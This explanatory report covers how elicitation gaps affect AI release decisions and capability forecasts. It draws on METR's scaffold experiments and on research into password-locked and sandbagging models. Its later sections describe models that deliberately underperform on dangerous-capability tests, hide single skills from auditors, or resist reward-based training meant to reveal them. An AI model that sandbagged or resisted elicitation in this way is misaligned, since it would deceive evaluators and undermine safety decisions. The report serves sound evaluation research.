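# How gaps in capability elicitation affect AI release decisions and capability forecasts

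## What an elicitation gap is and why it affects decisions and forecasts

Elicitation means getting an AI model to show what it can do. Testers do this by rewording the instructions, giving the model tools, letting it write for longer, or training it a little more. With little elicitation, a model usually scores lower than it could. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score on a given test and the score it could reach with stronger elicitation. A latent capability is a skill that does not appear in the test but does appear after modest elicitation.

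The gap matters because companies, governments and forecasters rely on test scores, and scores that are too low mislead them. Several companies that build the most capable models have published policies that tie safeguards to the results of tests for dangerous skills, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Governments also run their own tests. Forecasters extrapolate from past scores to predict what later models will do.

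### One model, two scores

Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, on 30 tasks before and after fine-tuning. The first test was zero-shot, meaning the model got only the instruction, with no worked examples or task-specific training. They then fine-tuned the model by training it further on a comparatively small set of examples, between 50 and 5,000 per task. Accuracy rose from 42% to 79% on questions from a medical entrance exam, from 20% to 95% on a puzzle about who holds which object after a series of swaps, and only from 85% to 90% on yes-or-no questions about a short passage.

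Not all of that gain is hidden skill. Je and Raffel counted an answer as right only if it matched the expected text exactly, so a correct answer in the wrong format scored zero. On a task that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another, fine-tuning raised the score from 26% zero-shot to 88%. The zero-shot score was worse than random guessing among the three labels, probably because many answers were in the wrong format.

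Prompting alone may not reveal the gap. In *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?*, von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort German survey answers into 22 categories. It agreed with human experts on 81% of answers with no examples in the prompt and 80% with one example per category. After fine-tuning on 4,048 expert-sorted answers, it agreed on 95% of the remaining 1,024. A tester who tried only prompts would have thought 81% was the model's limit. Much of the improvement came from replies like "???", which the experts categorized as "no reason" and the original model often left uncategorized.

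In this case, fine-tuning partly taught the model a filing convention rather than uncovering a skill it already had. That distinction matters less for a safety decision than it seems. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, judges whether elicitation was adequate by asking, in effect, "could another team rapidly and predictably improve model performance" on the test. Je and Raffel needed at most 5,000 examples per task and two Nvidia processors, so anyone who wants the skill can do the same, whether the training uncovers it or teaches the missing part.

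Both examples are harmless office work. Researchers have also found gaps in stronger models on riskier tasks, from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

### Where the extra capability comes from

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the first large run on general data, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Post-training is everything after that, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards outputs that do well on some measure. The model learns to follow instructions and use tools during post-training.

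A model's score can keep rising after all training has stopped. A better prompt may raise it, and so may a scaffold, the program around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and act over many steps. The score also depends on the token budget, which limits how much text the model can read and write on one task, and therefore how much computation it can use. A model that runs out of budget halfway through a problem fails it. The difference between a zero-shot and a fine-tuned score is therefore only part of the elicitation gap. A fine-tuned model tested without tools and on a small budget could still score higher with tools and a larger budget.

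The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, lists further techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, such as generating many answers and picking the best, or having several copies of a model criticise one another. AISI uses these techniques because testers who skip them may badly underestimate what a skilled or malicious user could get out of the model. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as using five to twenty times the training compute would have. Researchers call that multiple the compute-equivalent gain.

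Better elicitation does not have to be expensive. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) reports gains of more than 40% on a set of hacking exercises for under $36 of computing. Repeatedly rewriting the prompt in response to results worked better than giving the model more attempts.

### Why a test score is a lower bound

A model that completes a task can do it, barring a memorised answer or a bug in the scoring, but a model can fail for many reasons. METR's guidelines for testers sort failures by how easily someone could fix them. Spurious failures have little to do with ability. For example, the software might cut off the instructions, or the model might refuse on ethical grounds, which a small amount of fine-tuning would undo. Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. Trade-offs fall in between, because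 a fix for one task causes trouble on another, as when a model checks every step so carefully that it uses up its token budget.

METR advises testers to fix spurious failures or count them as successes. For real failures, testers should make an honest attempt to fix them using a separate set of practice tasks, then count any that remain as failures. METR called these categories informed guesses and had not yet tested them by experiment.

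Even careful testing shows only the minimum a model can do. *The Evals Gap* (2024), by Apollo Research, which tests models for developers and governments, points out that evaluators have no principled way to measure how hard they tried and cannot establish an upper limit on capability by testing. It compares this with jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Developers search for jailbreaks before release, but users have nearly always found one within hours or days. A few testers with a few weeks cannot match what a large public will try. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which governs its releases, likewise treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

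Apollo uses "evals gap" to mean that there are too few good tests to support the decisions that depend on them. This differs from the elicitation gap, although *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) uses "evals gap" for both. Weak elicitation is one cause of the shortage. The other causes are that some tests company policies call for do not exist yet, and those that do exist cover only a few of the ways a model could cause harm.

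### A decision rule with a safety margin

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer has said that stronger safeguards are needed. If the score is a lower bound, comparing it directly with the threshold is a mistake, because the true capability may be on the other side. METR's example protocol has the developer measure the model, adjust the result for further elicitation and scaling, and only then compare it with the threshold. It also asks for a confidence interval: if the interval includes the threshold, the developer runs the tests again or treats the model as over the line. Put together, the release can go ahead without the stronger safeguards only if

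$$S + G + E < T$$

where $S$ is the measured score, $G$ the expected gain from further elicitation, $E$ an allowance for error and $T$ the threshold. The sum $G + E$ is the safety margin, the distance a developer keeps between score and threshold to allow for capability that the test missed or that someone may add later.

Suppose a developer has a 100-point test of a model's ability to break into networks and sets a threshold of 60. The model scores 45 zero-shot, and the developer adds 4 points for error based on repeated runs. With no margin added for elicitation, the total is 49, which is below the threshold, so the model passes. The developer then fine-tunes the model on a few thousand examples, and it scores 62, which is over the threshold even without any margin.

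If the developer instead skips the fine-tuning and estimates the gain, an estimate of 17 points gives 66, and the rule correctly flags the model. But an estimate of 8 gives 57, and the model passes when it should not. The rule therefore depends on an accurate $G$, which is hard to guess. In Je and Raffel's experiment, it was 5 points on one task and 75 on another. They also found that the zero-shot score was a poor guide to how quickly fine-tuning would help. It is safest to do the fine-tuning, after which $G$ has to cover only what a later or better-equipped team could add.

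$E$ is also hard to estimate. Repeated runs measure how much a score varies by chance, but not whether the test resembles the real task. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that protective measures must go beyond the demonstrated capability by an amount nobody can state with confidence. In 2024, METR responded by using a very wide margin. It scored models in hours of human work and judged that a model scoring below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even if the developer later built a version with four times the effective compute.

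### Who will do the eliciting

$G$ depends on the model, on who has access to it, and on what they can change. The widest access comes with the weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can run and fine-tune it.

| Who has access | What they can change | What the test should include |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users of a model on the company's servers | Prompts, tools, scaffolds | Strong prompting, the best available scaffold, a generous token budget |
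| Customers with fine-tuning access | The same, plus training on their own data under the company's moderation | Fine-tuning on data that could slip past the moderation |
| Thieves who copy the weights | Anything, with no company watching | Fine-tuning without restrictions, at the thieves' likely skill and budget |
| Anyone at all, for an open-weight model | Anything, for as long as copies exist | Fine-tuning at a large budget, plus a margin for techniques still to come |

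Under OpenAI's framework, testers should fine-tune a model if the company plans to release its weights, and a decision to offer fine-tuning on an existing model can require a new assessment. So a model can be fit for release through the company's servers but not as a download, even though its score is the same. Moderation limits what customers can do with fine-tuning access, but *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) still describes such access as a major security risk.

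Joshua Clymer's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, published by Redwood Research, distinguishes two kinds of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation sets an upper bound on what people could get from a model by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning it. Generalization-bounding elicitation sets an upper bound on what the model itself might do in deployment, when inputs bring out behaviour that the test did not. In both cases the developer uses a "bounding adversary", a stand-in at least as dangerous as the person or model it replaces.

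A red team, a group that the developer pays to attack the model, stands in for human attackers, and the developer compares the two groups' labour and skill. In Clymer's example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more people and more skill than all the lone terrorists who might attack the model. This comparison fails over time for an open-weight model, because no red team can stand in for the whole machine-learning research community and everything it will publish. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, it can repeat the tests as techniques improve and respond to what it finds.

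The main worry about the model itself is sandbagging, which means performing below its ability in a test, either as its own strategy or because someone trained it to. Fine-tuning on the dangerous task may remove sandbagging, but only if the model also underperforms in training. Clymer imagines ten dangerous tasks, with five used for training and five, including collusion between models, used for testing. A poor score on collusion is weak evidence that the model can't collude, since it may be holding back on that task alone. Training on human demonstrations also may not bring out strategies better than those humans can demonstrate.

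Clymer defines elicitation as a procedure that puts an upper bound on performance, and Apollo denies that testing can supply one, but they are talking about different quantities. A test by itself gives a lower bound on what the model can do. Combined with a credible argument about who will try to elicit its capabilities, with what resources and for how long, the test can give an upper bound on what those people will achieve. This is a weaker claim than an upper bound on what the model can do, but it is enough for many release decisions.

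### Two ways to be wrong

A developer that underestimates a model's capabilities can release it without the safeguards it needs, and someone else can then find the capability it missed. If the model runs only on the company's servers, the damage may be limited because the company can add safeguards or withdraw the model, but it can't recall weights it has published.

Overestimation happens when a test inflates the model's score, or when testers get results that no realistic attacker could. A model may have seen the answers in training, or a bug may give full marks to a wrong solution. AISI notes that malicious actors differ widely in technical ability, expertise and computing power, so a result that took a specialist team and a large budget may be a poor estimate of what a lone amateur would get. Overestimation leads to delays, safeguards against a risk that doesn't exist, and the loss of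 benefits the model would have brought. Apollo Research expects developers facing months of delay to dispute the tests, perhaps in court.

METR handles the second error by setting early thresholds low and keeping the first response modest. A developer whose model crosses one would often pause and build better tests before adopting expensive protections. This works if waiting does the developer little harm, which a company in a close race may deny.

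Elicitation gaps also affect forecasts. A forecaster who extends a trend in test scores is predicting scores under the kind of elicitation that produced the trend. If testers consistently failed to draw out some of the models' capability, the predicted dates for reaching a given capability will be too late. If elicitation improved over the period, some of the rise in scores reflects better testing, and the forecaster will mistake it for improvement in the models.

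Capability forecasts often use a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability such as 50% or 80%. The forecast dates shift with the token budget used in the test. Correcting for this requires knowing how each score was produced, and published papers often leave that out. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21% of full-text articles on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, disclosed whether that reasoning was switched on.

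## METR's measurement of GPT-4: what post-training and better agents added

In March 2024, METR tried to estimate the size of $G$, the part of the safety margin that covers further elicitation. It tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 in the same simple scaffold: the raw pre-trained model, the first public release, and the June 2023 update. It then improved the scaffold around the June version.

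### The experiment

The test had 195 tasks in 12 families. Question answering and reasoning carried 61% of the weight, coding and computer administration 36%, cybersecurity 2% and AI research 1%. In one family the model had to repair a faulty server. In another it had to keep a program running while a hostile program tried to shut it down. METR had not used any of the tasks while developing its agents. (An agent is a model together with the scaffold that lets it act step by step.)

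The four scaffolds roughly followed METR's progress over the previous year. The first gave the model a short prompt and let it run Bash commands and Python code. The second used OpenAI's own format for messages and tool calls. The third added more tools, including file editing, web browsing and image viewing. In the fourth, the model wrote eight actions at every step, and a copy of the model that METR had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings picked the best.

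Each agent could use 500,000 tokens per task, which METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution needed. Success rates had levelled off by that point, so these agents were not failing because they had too few tokens.

Raw GPT-4 scored 5±2% in the basic scaffold, and the June 2023 version scored 30±6%. METR gives the gain as 26 points, presumably from unrounded scores. The underlying model was the same, so the gain came from OpenAI's post-training. On these tasks, it was about as large as the gain METR got by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its most elaborate scaffold.

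METR's own improvements raised the score from 30±6% to 38±6% (95% confidence intervals). The increase was not statistically significant, but a rough calculation that treats the two scores as independent puts the true gain anywhere from zero to about 16 points. A developer setting a safety margin should care about the upper end of that range.

A scaffold can also lower a model's performance. METR ran the June model in two publicly available scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, and it did noticeably worse in both than in METR's own basic scaffold.

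METR firmly concluded that evaluators should fine-tune a model to follow instructions and act as an agent before they test it, because a test of the raw model would miss most of what it can do. It tentatively concluded that once a developer has competently fine-tuned a model for agent work, it is probably not easy to increase the model's abilities dramatically, though METR still expected "substantial headroom to remain".

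### Why the figures may be too high or too low

METR chose tasks it expected to be about the right difficulty for its agents. For some task families, it first ran an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo and kept the family only if that agent solved something. This favours tasks that GPT-4 agents can barely do and weaker agents can't, which inflates the differences between them. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. With more work, the raw model would probably have scored above 5%, and the 26-point difference would have been smaller.

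Other limitations may have made the gains look too small, and most of them concern the 8 points. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, which accepted example answers and probably adjusted a small part of the model. Someone with access to the weights might do much better. METR also left out obvious techniques, such as training the agent on human demonstrations. It put less work into its GPT-3.5 Turbo agents, which may have exaggerated the improvement from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 and made the gain from post-training look smaller by comparison.

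The choice of tasks matters most for release decisions. The tasks were mostly research and science questions, estimation problems and programming. METR thought it plausible that dangerous skills were further from what OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 to do, which would leave more of those skills to be elicited. The 8-point gain is therefore weak evidence of how much a determined team could add to, say, a model's ability to break into networks.

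### The elicitation procedure, step by step

METR published guidelines alongside the experiment, meant to help testers estimate what a model could do with a moderate amount of elicitation without having to do all of that elicitation.

Testers begin with basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and acting as an agent. They give the model their best scaffold, which must at least let it reason in writing, use a command line and handle tasks too long for its memory. If several versions of the model or scaffold exist, they use the one that scores highest.

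They then work on a development set, which contains practice tasks separate from the test set used for the final score. They run the agent, read the failures, fix the most important causes and repeat. They can stop once they have dealt with all spurious failures and every major type of failure, or after dealing with the five biggest causes if new ones keep appearing.

Only then do they run the test set and sort what went wrong. Suppose three runs fail:

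- **The agent has to build a small web service. It writes half the code and suggests that the user finish the rest.** This is a spurious failure. An attentive person with no expertise could spot and correct it, and the same model tends to repeat it in the same direction. The testers can add a line to the prompt saying that nobody will help and run the task again. They can also correct the agent and let it continue, or count the run as a success.
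- **The agent has to train an image classifier. It keeps forgetting its earlier results and repeats experiments that have already failed.** METR classes trouble using earlier information as a real failure. The testers saw it on the development set and gave the agent a notes file, which didn't help. The failure stands.
- **The agent has to answer a question from a web page, but its browser doesn't display the table with the answer.** This looks like a bug, but METR counts it as a trade-off, because special code for this page might do nothing for the next one. If the testers decided during development to patch such failures, they patch this one too. Otherwise they improve the browser as best they can on the development set and accept the failures that remain.

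How failures are sorted can change the score a lot. In a hypothetical set of 20 test runs with 8 successes, 5 spurious failures, 4 real failures and 3 trade-offs, the uncorrected score is 40%. Counting the spurious failures as successes raises it to 65%, and also patching the trade-offs could raise it to 80%. A disputed label can therefore put a model on the other side of a capability threshold. Rerunning a task is more accurate than counting it as a success, because the agent may get past the spurious problem and then hit a real one. METR acknowledged that wrong labels could make the final estimate too high or too low.

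The guidelines also list warning signs. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the testers tuned the agent to the practice tasks. Scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on repeated runs of one task suggest an ambiguous task, a crashing agent or a lucky guess. Frequent failure on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation. If the score drops noticeably after testers exclude or repeat runs, METR regards that as evidence of gaming, because these corrections are meant to remove underestimates. Testers should also run the whole procedure on a familiar model such as GPT-4 and check that its score looks reasonable.

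Finally, the testers write a report that explains every run without a perfect score. They also sign a statement that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that they believe their safety margin is sufficient. An outside reviewer can check the labels against the transcripts. Ideally, another team later tries to beat the score, which would show whether the statement was right.

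When METR published this, it had not yet carried out a full evaluation with the method or tested its sorting of failures. It thought a small, experienced team could finish the work within a month. Later that year METR applied the approach to GPT-4o on 77 tasks, and its testers still use the main steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how they choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small development set, then run a larger test set six times.

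### How a new scaffold changed o1-preview's ranking

OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, was a harder case. OpenAI gave METR access to an early version on 26 August 2024 and to o1-preview itself on 3 September, and testing ended on 9 September. The September 2024 version of OpenAI's *o1 system card*, which describes the model's safety tests, summarises the results.

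In a basic scaffold, o1-preview scored below models that were already public. It struggled to use tools and respond to feedback, but it was good at making plans and writing code in one go. METR then adapted the scaffold to those strengths. The new agent chose among several options at each step, and o1-preview gave advice to other models. This agent scored about as well as the best public model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did in the basic scaffold. The same changes had smaller, mixed effects on other models, so they were not a general improvement. The new score also partly reflects the work of the other models, which acted on o1-preview's advice.

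A tester who stopped after the first result would have ranked o1-preview behind models that were already public. Even after the changes, METR thought that only a small proportion of the failures reflected fundamental limits, and it could not confidently put an upper bound on the model's abilities. METR's own guidelines require testers to attest that they know of no easy improvement, and METR expected a little fine-tuning to help, so the elicitation was unfinished by that standard.

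OpenAI still released o1-preview. It had classified the model as medium risk based on its own evaluations, and its rules allowed it to deploy models at that level. A week or two of outside testing could show that the first score was too low, but not by how much.

METR found the same pattern when it tested an early version of the full o1 model. The December version of OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) reports that METR judged about 70% of the remaining failures likely to be spurious, even after it had tailored the scaffold. METR did not know what tool format OpenAI had used in training, which is an avoidable cause of weak elicitation. OpenAI has since acted on this by supplying a guide to help outside testers set up Codex, its own coding scaffold, for the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that METR (2026) published in June.

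The o1 results are consistent with METR's tentative conclusion about GPT-4, which applied to models that a developer had already trained well for agent work. OpenAI had trained o1-preview to reason, but the model still struggled to use the tools METR gave it.

### Do commercial scaffolds beat METR's own?

By 2025 companies were putting far more work into scaffolds than METR could. Anthropic tunes Claude Code to its own models, and OpenAI does the same with Codex. If competent post-training leaves little capability for a better scaffold to elicit, these products should not do much better than a simple scaffold.

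METR tested models in both Claude Code and Codex and saw no major improvement. It tried Claude Code with two Anthropic models, beginning in April 2025, and later Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The 2026 essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argued that METR was missing much of the recent progress because it tested no models in either product, which METR corrected in the comments.

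METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares those two agents with METR's two usual scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop of acting and looking at the result. Triframe, which METR first built for o1-preview, rates several possible actions before taking one. METR compared the length of task that each agent could complete, recalculating the result on many random resamples of the data. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, while GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

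METR may have slightly underestimated the commercial products. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help to a user who didn't exist, and METR's 2024 guidelines count similar misunderstandings of the setting as spurious failures. METR thought that prompts telling the agents not to give up early might help moderately. A lack of tokens doesn't seem to have limited Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, since giving it four times as many barely changed the result.

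Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, reached a similar result. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold with a single tool, and then repeated the same combinations unchanged, a control that most comparisons lack. On 45 hard programming tasks, changing the scaffold altered 13% of outcomes at the median, the same as repeating the run. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average across four models.

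Liu and Han's calculations also help interpret METR's old result. With 445 tasks, they could detect a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time, but with 45 tasks they would detect a difference of 12 points only about half the time. METR had 195 tasks, so it could easily have missed a real gain of 8 points.

Scaffolds also seem to matter less than they used to, at least for fixing bugs in real software. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected published scores from different scaffolds. The scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The later range combines two models, and higher scores have less room to rise, so the comparison suggests a narrowing but doesn't measure it precisely.

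### Where the scaffold still matters

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap. Models were given 39 tasks that required reproducing published research from its code and data. GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% in CORE-Agent, a scaffold made for this benchmark, and 94.9% in Codex. Claude Opus 4.6 did best in CORE-Agent, scoring 100%, compared with 92.3% in Claude Code. A tester who chose CORE-Agent because it worked well for Opus 4.6 would have underestimated GPT-5.4 by about 44 points.

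This result is also a problem for METR's way of sorting failures. Of the 26 failed runs in CORE-Agent, most of them by GPT-5.4, 14 came from computing the wrong quantity. A tester reading those transcripts would probably classify the failures as real. Yet GPT-5.4 failed only two tasks in Codex, so changing the scaffold eliminated many of the failures.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports that the choice of scaffold moved Claude Opus 4.7's score by as much as 28 points on GAIA, a set of general research questions. GAIA also supplied a fifth of the weight in METR's 2024 test. The 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14 points. Starace also switched off reasoning in every model and gave the simplest scaffold a different web tool. Scaffolds that make the model write a plan may have replaced some of the missing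 reasoning, so the gap could be smaller in normal use. Starace had predicted that the strongest models would depend least on the scaffold, but among Anthropic's models, Opus gained the most on the harder questions.

How well a coding scaffold performs can depend on the model. Liu and Han found that OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, a deficit associated with replies that hit the length limit, which OpenCode did not continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found a similar pattern in results for 18 models, where a scaffold that helped one model could hurt another. They recommend measuring a model's maximum ability by running it in several scaffolds and taking the best score. The extra work is small compared with the consequences of a wrong release decision, but testers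 have to check the best-scoring runs for cheating, because METR believes that a scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

METR's tentative conclusion has mostly held within its original limits. If the developer has trained a model well for agent work and the scaffold suits it, another good scaffold usually adds only a few points on programming tasks. But the claim can never be wrong if people decide only afterwards whether the earlier work was "competent", because they can attribute any large gain to incompetence. Testers therefore need signs they can see beforehand. Most of o1's failures looked fixable, which was one such sign, but testers running GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent would have had to try a second scaffold.

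The conclusion also may not hold for other kinds of elicitation. METR's GPT-4 agents stopped improving before 500,000 tokens, but the token budget made a real difference to the measured hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview. None of these scaffold comparisons involved retraining the model, which anyone who has the weights can do.

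## Models trained to hide a skill: what fine-tuning recovers

METR could measure how much its better scaffolds raised GPT-4's score, but not how much higher the score could go, because nobody knew the best score GPT-4 could reach. Every test of an ordinary model has this problem. If fine-tuning raises a score from 40% to 60%, the tester can't tell whether the model's full ability is 62% or 95%.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, solved this by building models with a known answer. A password-locked model does a task well only when the prompt contains a password. Without the password, it imitates a much weaker model. The researchers measure the full ability with the password, then put the password aside and try to restore the skill by other means. The share they recover is

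$$R = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{locked}}}{A_{\text{password}} - A_{\text{locked}}}$$

where the three $A$s are the model's accuracy after elicitation, without the password and with it. If a model scores 10% locked, 60% with the password and 55% after fine-tuning, then $R$ is 0.9, and the tester has missed a tenth of the hidden skill.

### Why a model might hold back

Password-locked models mainly simulate sandbagging, one cause of the elicitation gap. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024) showed that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could already sandbag when prompted, doing badly on tests for dangerous skills while maintaining their performance on harmless ones.

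A developer might want a low score too, since a high one can bring delays and expensive safeguards. Greenblatt and colleagues compare sandbagging by developers to Volkswagen hiding its cars' emissions. Some rules now require developers to guard against sandbagging. A model can also underperform without being explicitly told to, as one unmodified model did in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice and colleagues, 2024).

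Some skills become hidden without anyone intending it. Greenblatt and colleagues cite earlier work in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Training meant to remove dangerous knowledge may only hide it. Researchers know of few such natural cases, which is another reason to build artificial ones.

### How many demonstrations it took

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models with about 7 billion parameters on four main tasks: solving programming problems, solving mathematics problems, answering academic multiple-choice questions, and explaining mistakes in code. They then fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers to prompts that did not include the password. GPT-4 wrote the answers for programming and mathematics.

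On the tasks that required a long answer, a single demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. The multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. A one-letter answer carries less information than a worked solution and is easier for a model to memorise.

Fine-tuning brought the models close to their full ability on every task except explaining mistakes in code. For that task, the researchers had used reinforcement learning to produce the hidden skill, and the resulting model's answers were better training examples than the reference explanations. Fine-tuning on those answers instead nearly eliminated the shortfall.

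The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed far below what they could do with the password, however many examples they were trained on. This matters for release decisions because Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous biological and hacking skills by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues argue that their result weakens the conclusions we can draw from such a test.

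Training on one kind of problem also restored skill on others. Examples from one area of mathematics, or one level of difficulty, worked as well as examples from the whole range. The skill came back across areas even when each area had its own password. Training on programming helped with mathematics, and vice versa. Transfer between academic subjects in the multiple-choice test was less consistent.

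### When nobody can supply a good answer

Testers can recognise success at some dangerous skills that they can't demonstrate themselves. Greenblatt and colleagues tried reinforcement learning for these cases. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers, the researchers trained it on the best 64, and they repeated this 50 times.

Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and in explaining mistakes, provided the locked model was already right often enough. It worked less well in mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, a small model that is very bad at the subject. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model sometimes does, and this model produced too few correct solutions to reward. Training on a few mediocre demonstrations before reinforcement learning often helped.

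A model can also resist the method deliberately. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that reward-based training failed to recover the skill in some models trained to resist it, while training on demonstrations restored the skill quickly.

So the reliable method needs good demonstrations, which will be hardest to get when a model's hidden ability exceeds its testers' own. An evaluator can find someone to write a good answer to an undergraduate biology question, but may not find anyone who can demonstrate a kind of attack that no human has carried out.

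### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared

Prompting is more convenient than fine-tuning, which takes a separate training run for each skill. As Redwood Research points out, a developer can test many skills by prompting one "helpful-only" model, a version not trained to refuse requests.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) compared prompting and fine-tuning with activation steering, which alters a model's internal activity as it runs without changing its weights. They tested ordinary password-locked models and a new version whose hidden skill was harder to recover. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the skill in both kinds of model, but steering failed. On programming, only fine-tuning recovered it in the harder version. Combining techniques seemed to help, but they concluded that evaluators should fine-tune whenever they can. *Eliciting sandbagged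 LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes fine-tuning on correct answers as the most widely adopted approach.

Prompting may have worked because the models' skills were only weakly locked. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to make their models resist clever prompts, and warned that such models were therefore a poor test of prompting.

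The failure of steering depended on the method used. The usual method pushes a model's internal activity in some direction by a fixed amount. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, instead set the activity to the value it has when the model is performing honestly. On multiple-choice questions, this recovered 94% to 101% of the gap in eleven locked models, as much as fine-tuning did.

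In one small model, the researchers could see why a push often fails. Accuracy stayed low until the setting was about 60% of the way from its locked value to its honest one, then rose sharply. A push that stops short of that point barely improves accuracy, even though the model has the skill.

On the models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, Le and colleagues' method recovered 99% and 94% of the gap in two password-locked versions of Mistral 7B but only 44% in a version of Gemma 2 9B. It failed on Le and colleagues' own reproduction of the harder type. The method also needs a few examples of the model performing at full ability, which the researchers could get by using the password. An outside tester would have to find another way to get them, so fine-tuning is still the safer choice.

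### When the testers don't know which models are holding back

In those experiments the researchers knew they were working with a locked model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, describes a test without that knowledge. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and another team had to work out which ones.

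The investigators classified only one model in five correctly without training the models, and two in five when they could train them. Prompting misled them because it also raised the scores of honest models.

Fine-tuning was much better at restoring hidden skills than at identifying sandbagging models. One correct demonstration of the test task, taken from a stronger model, was enough to restore full performance in both underperforming models. The investigators ran out of time to try this on one of them, so that result came from a later analysis. Training on other tasks largely restored performance in the model that underperformed broadly, but not in the one that hid a single skill.

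That last result is probably consistent with the easy transfer that Greenblatt and colleagues found, despite the apparent conflict. Their models were locked on the training problems as well as the test problems, so learning to answer the training problems properly could remove the whole lock. A model that hides one skill already does its best on everything else, so training it on other tasks leaves the lock in place. A tester who suspects a model of hiding a particular skill therefore has to train it on that skill.

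Some honest models also improved. One gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions after a single demonstration, so the investigators continued to suspect it. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers focus for now on removing possible sandbagging through training, because that is easier than detecting it.

That is usually enough for a release decision, because a customer with fine-tuning access could also get the extra 10 points from the honest model. Why the model scored low matters more for deciding whether to trust it with other work.

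### Revealing a skill or teaching one

A higher score after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the model already had the skill. One test in the auditing game was tic-tac-toe against an opponent that always answered the same moves in the same way. After seeing one won game, most models scored close to 100%, because they could win by repeating it. One of the underperforming models, on the test where it held back, gained about 35 points from a demonstration but only 13 from the password, so fine-tuning did more than unlock the hidden skill.

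Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain why accuracy can't settle the matter. A latent skill and an absent one can produce the same zero-shot score, and training can raise both. They propose measuring how much the model had to take in from the examples:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - nL$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's loss on example $i$ just before it trains on that example. Loss measures how far the model was from expecting the right answer, and a blind guess among four options has a loss of 2 bits. $L$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples, and $n$ is the number of training examples. EDL, the excess description length, is therefore the extra loss the model accumulated while it was still learning.

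Suppose two models guess blindly on four-option questions, and each trains on 1,000 examples and ends with a loss of 0.2 bits. The first reaches that loss after one example, so its EDL is 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 bits. The second improves steadily throughout, with an average loss of 1.1 bits, so its EDL is 1,000 × (1.1 − 0.2) = 900 bits. Although both models start and finish with the same accuracy, the difference in EDL suggests that the first already had the skill and the second learned it during training.

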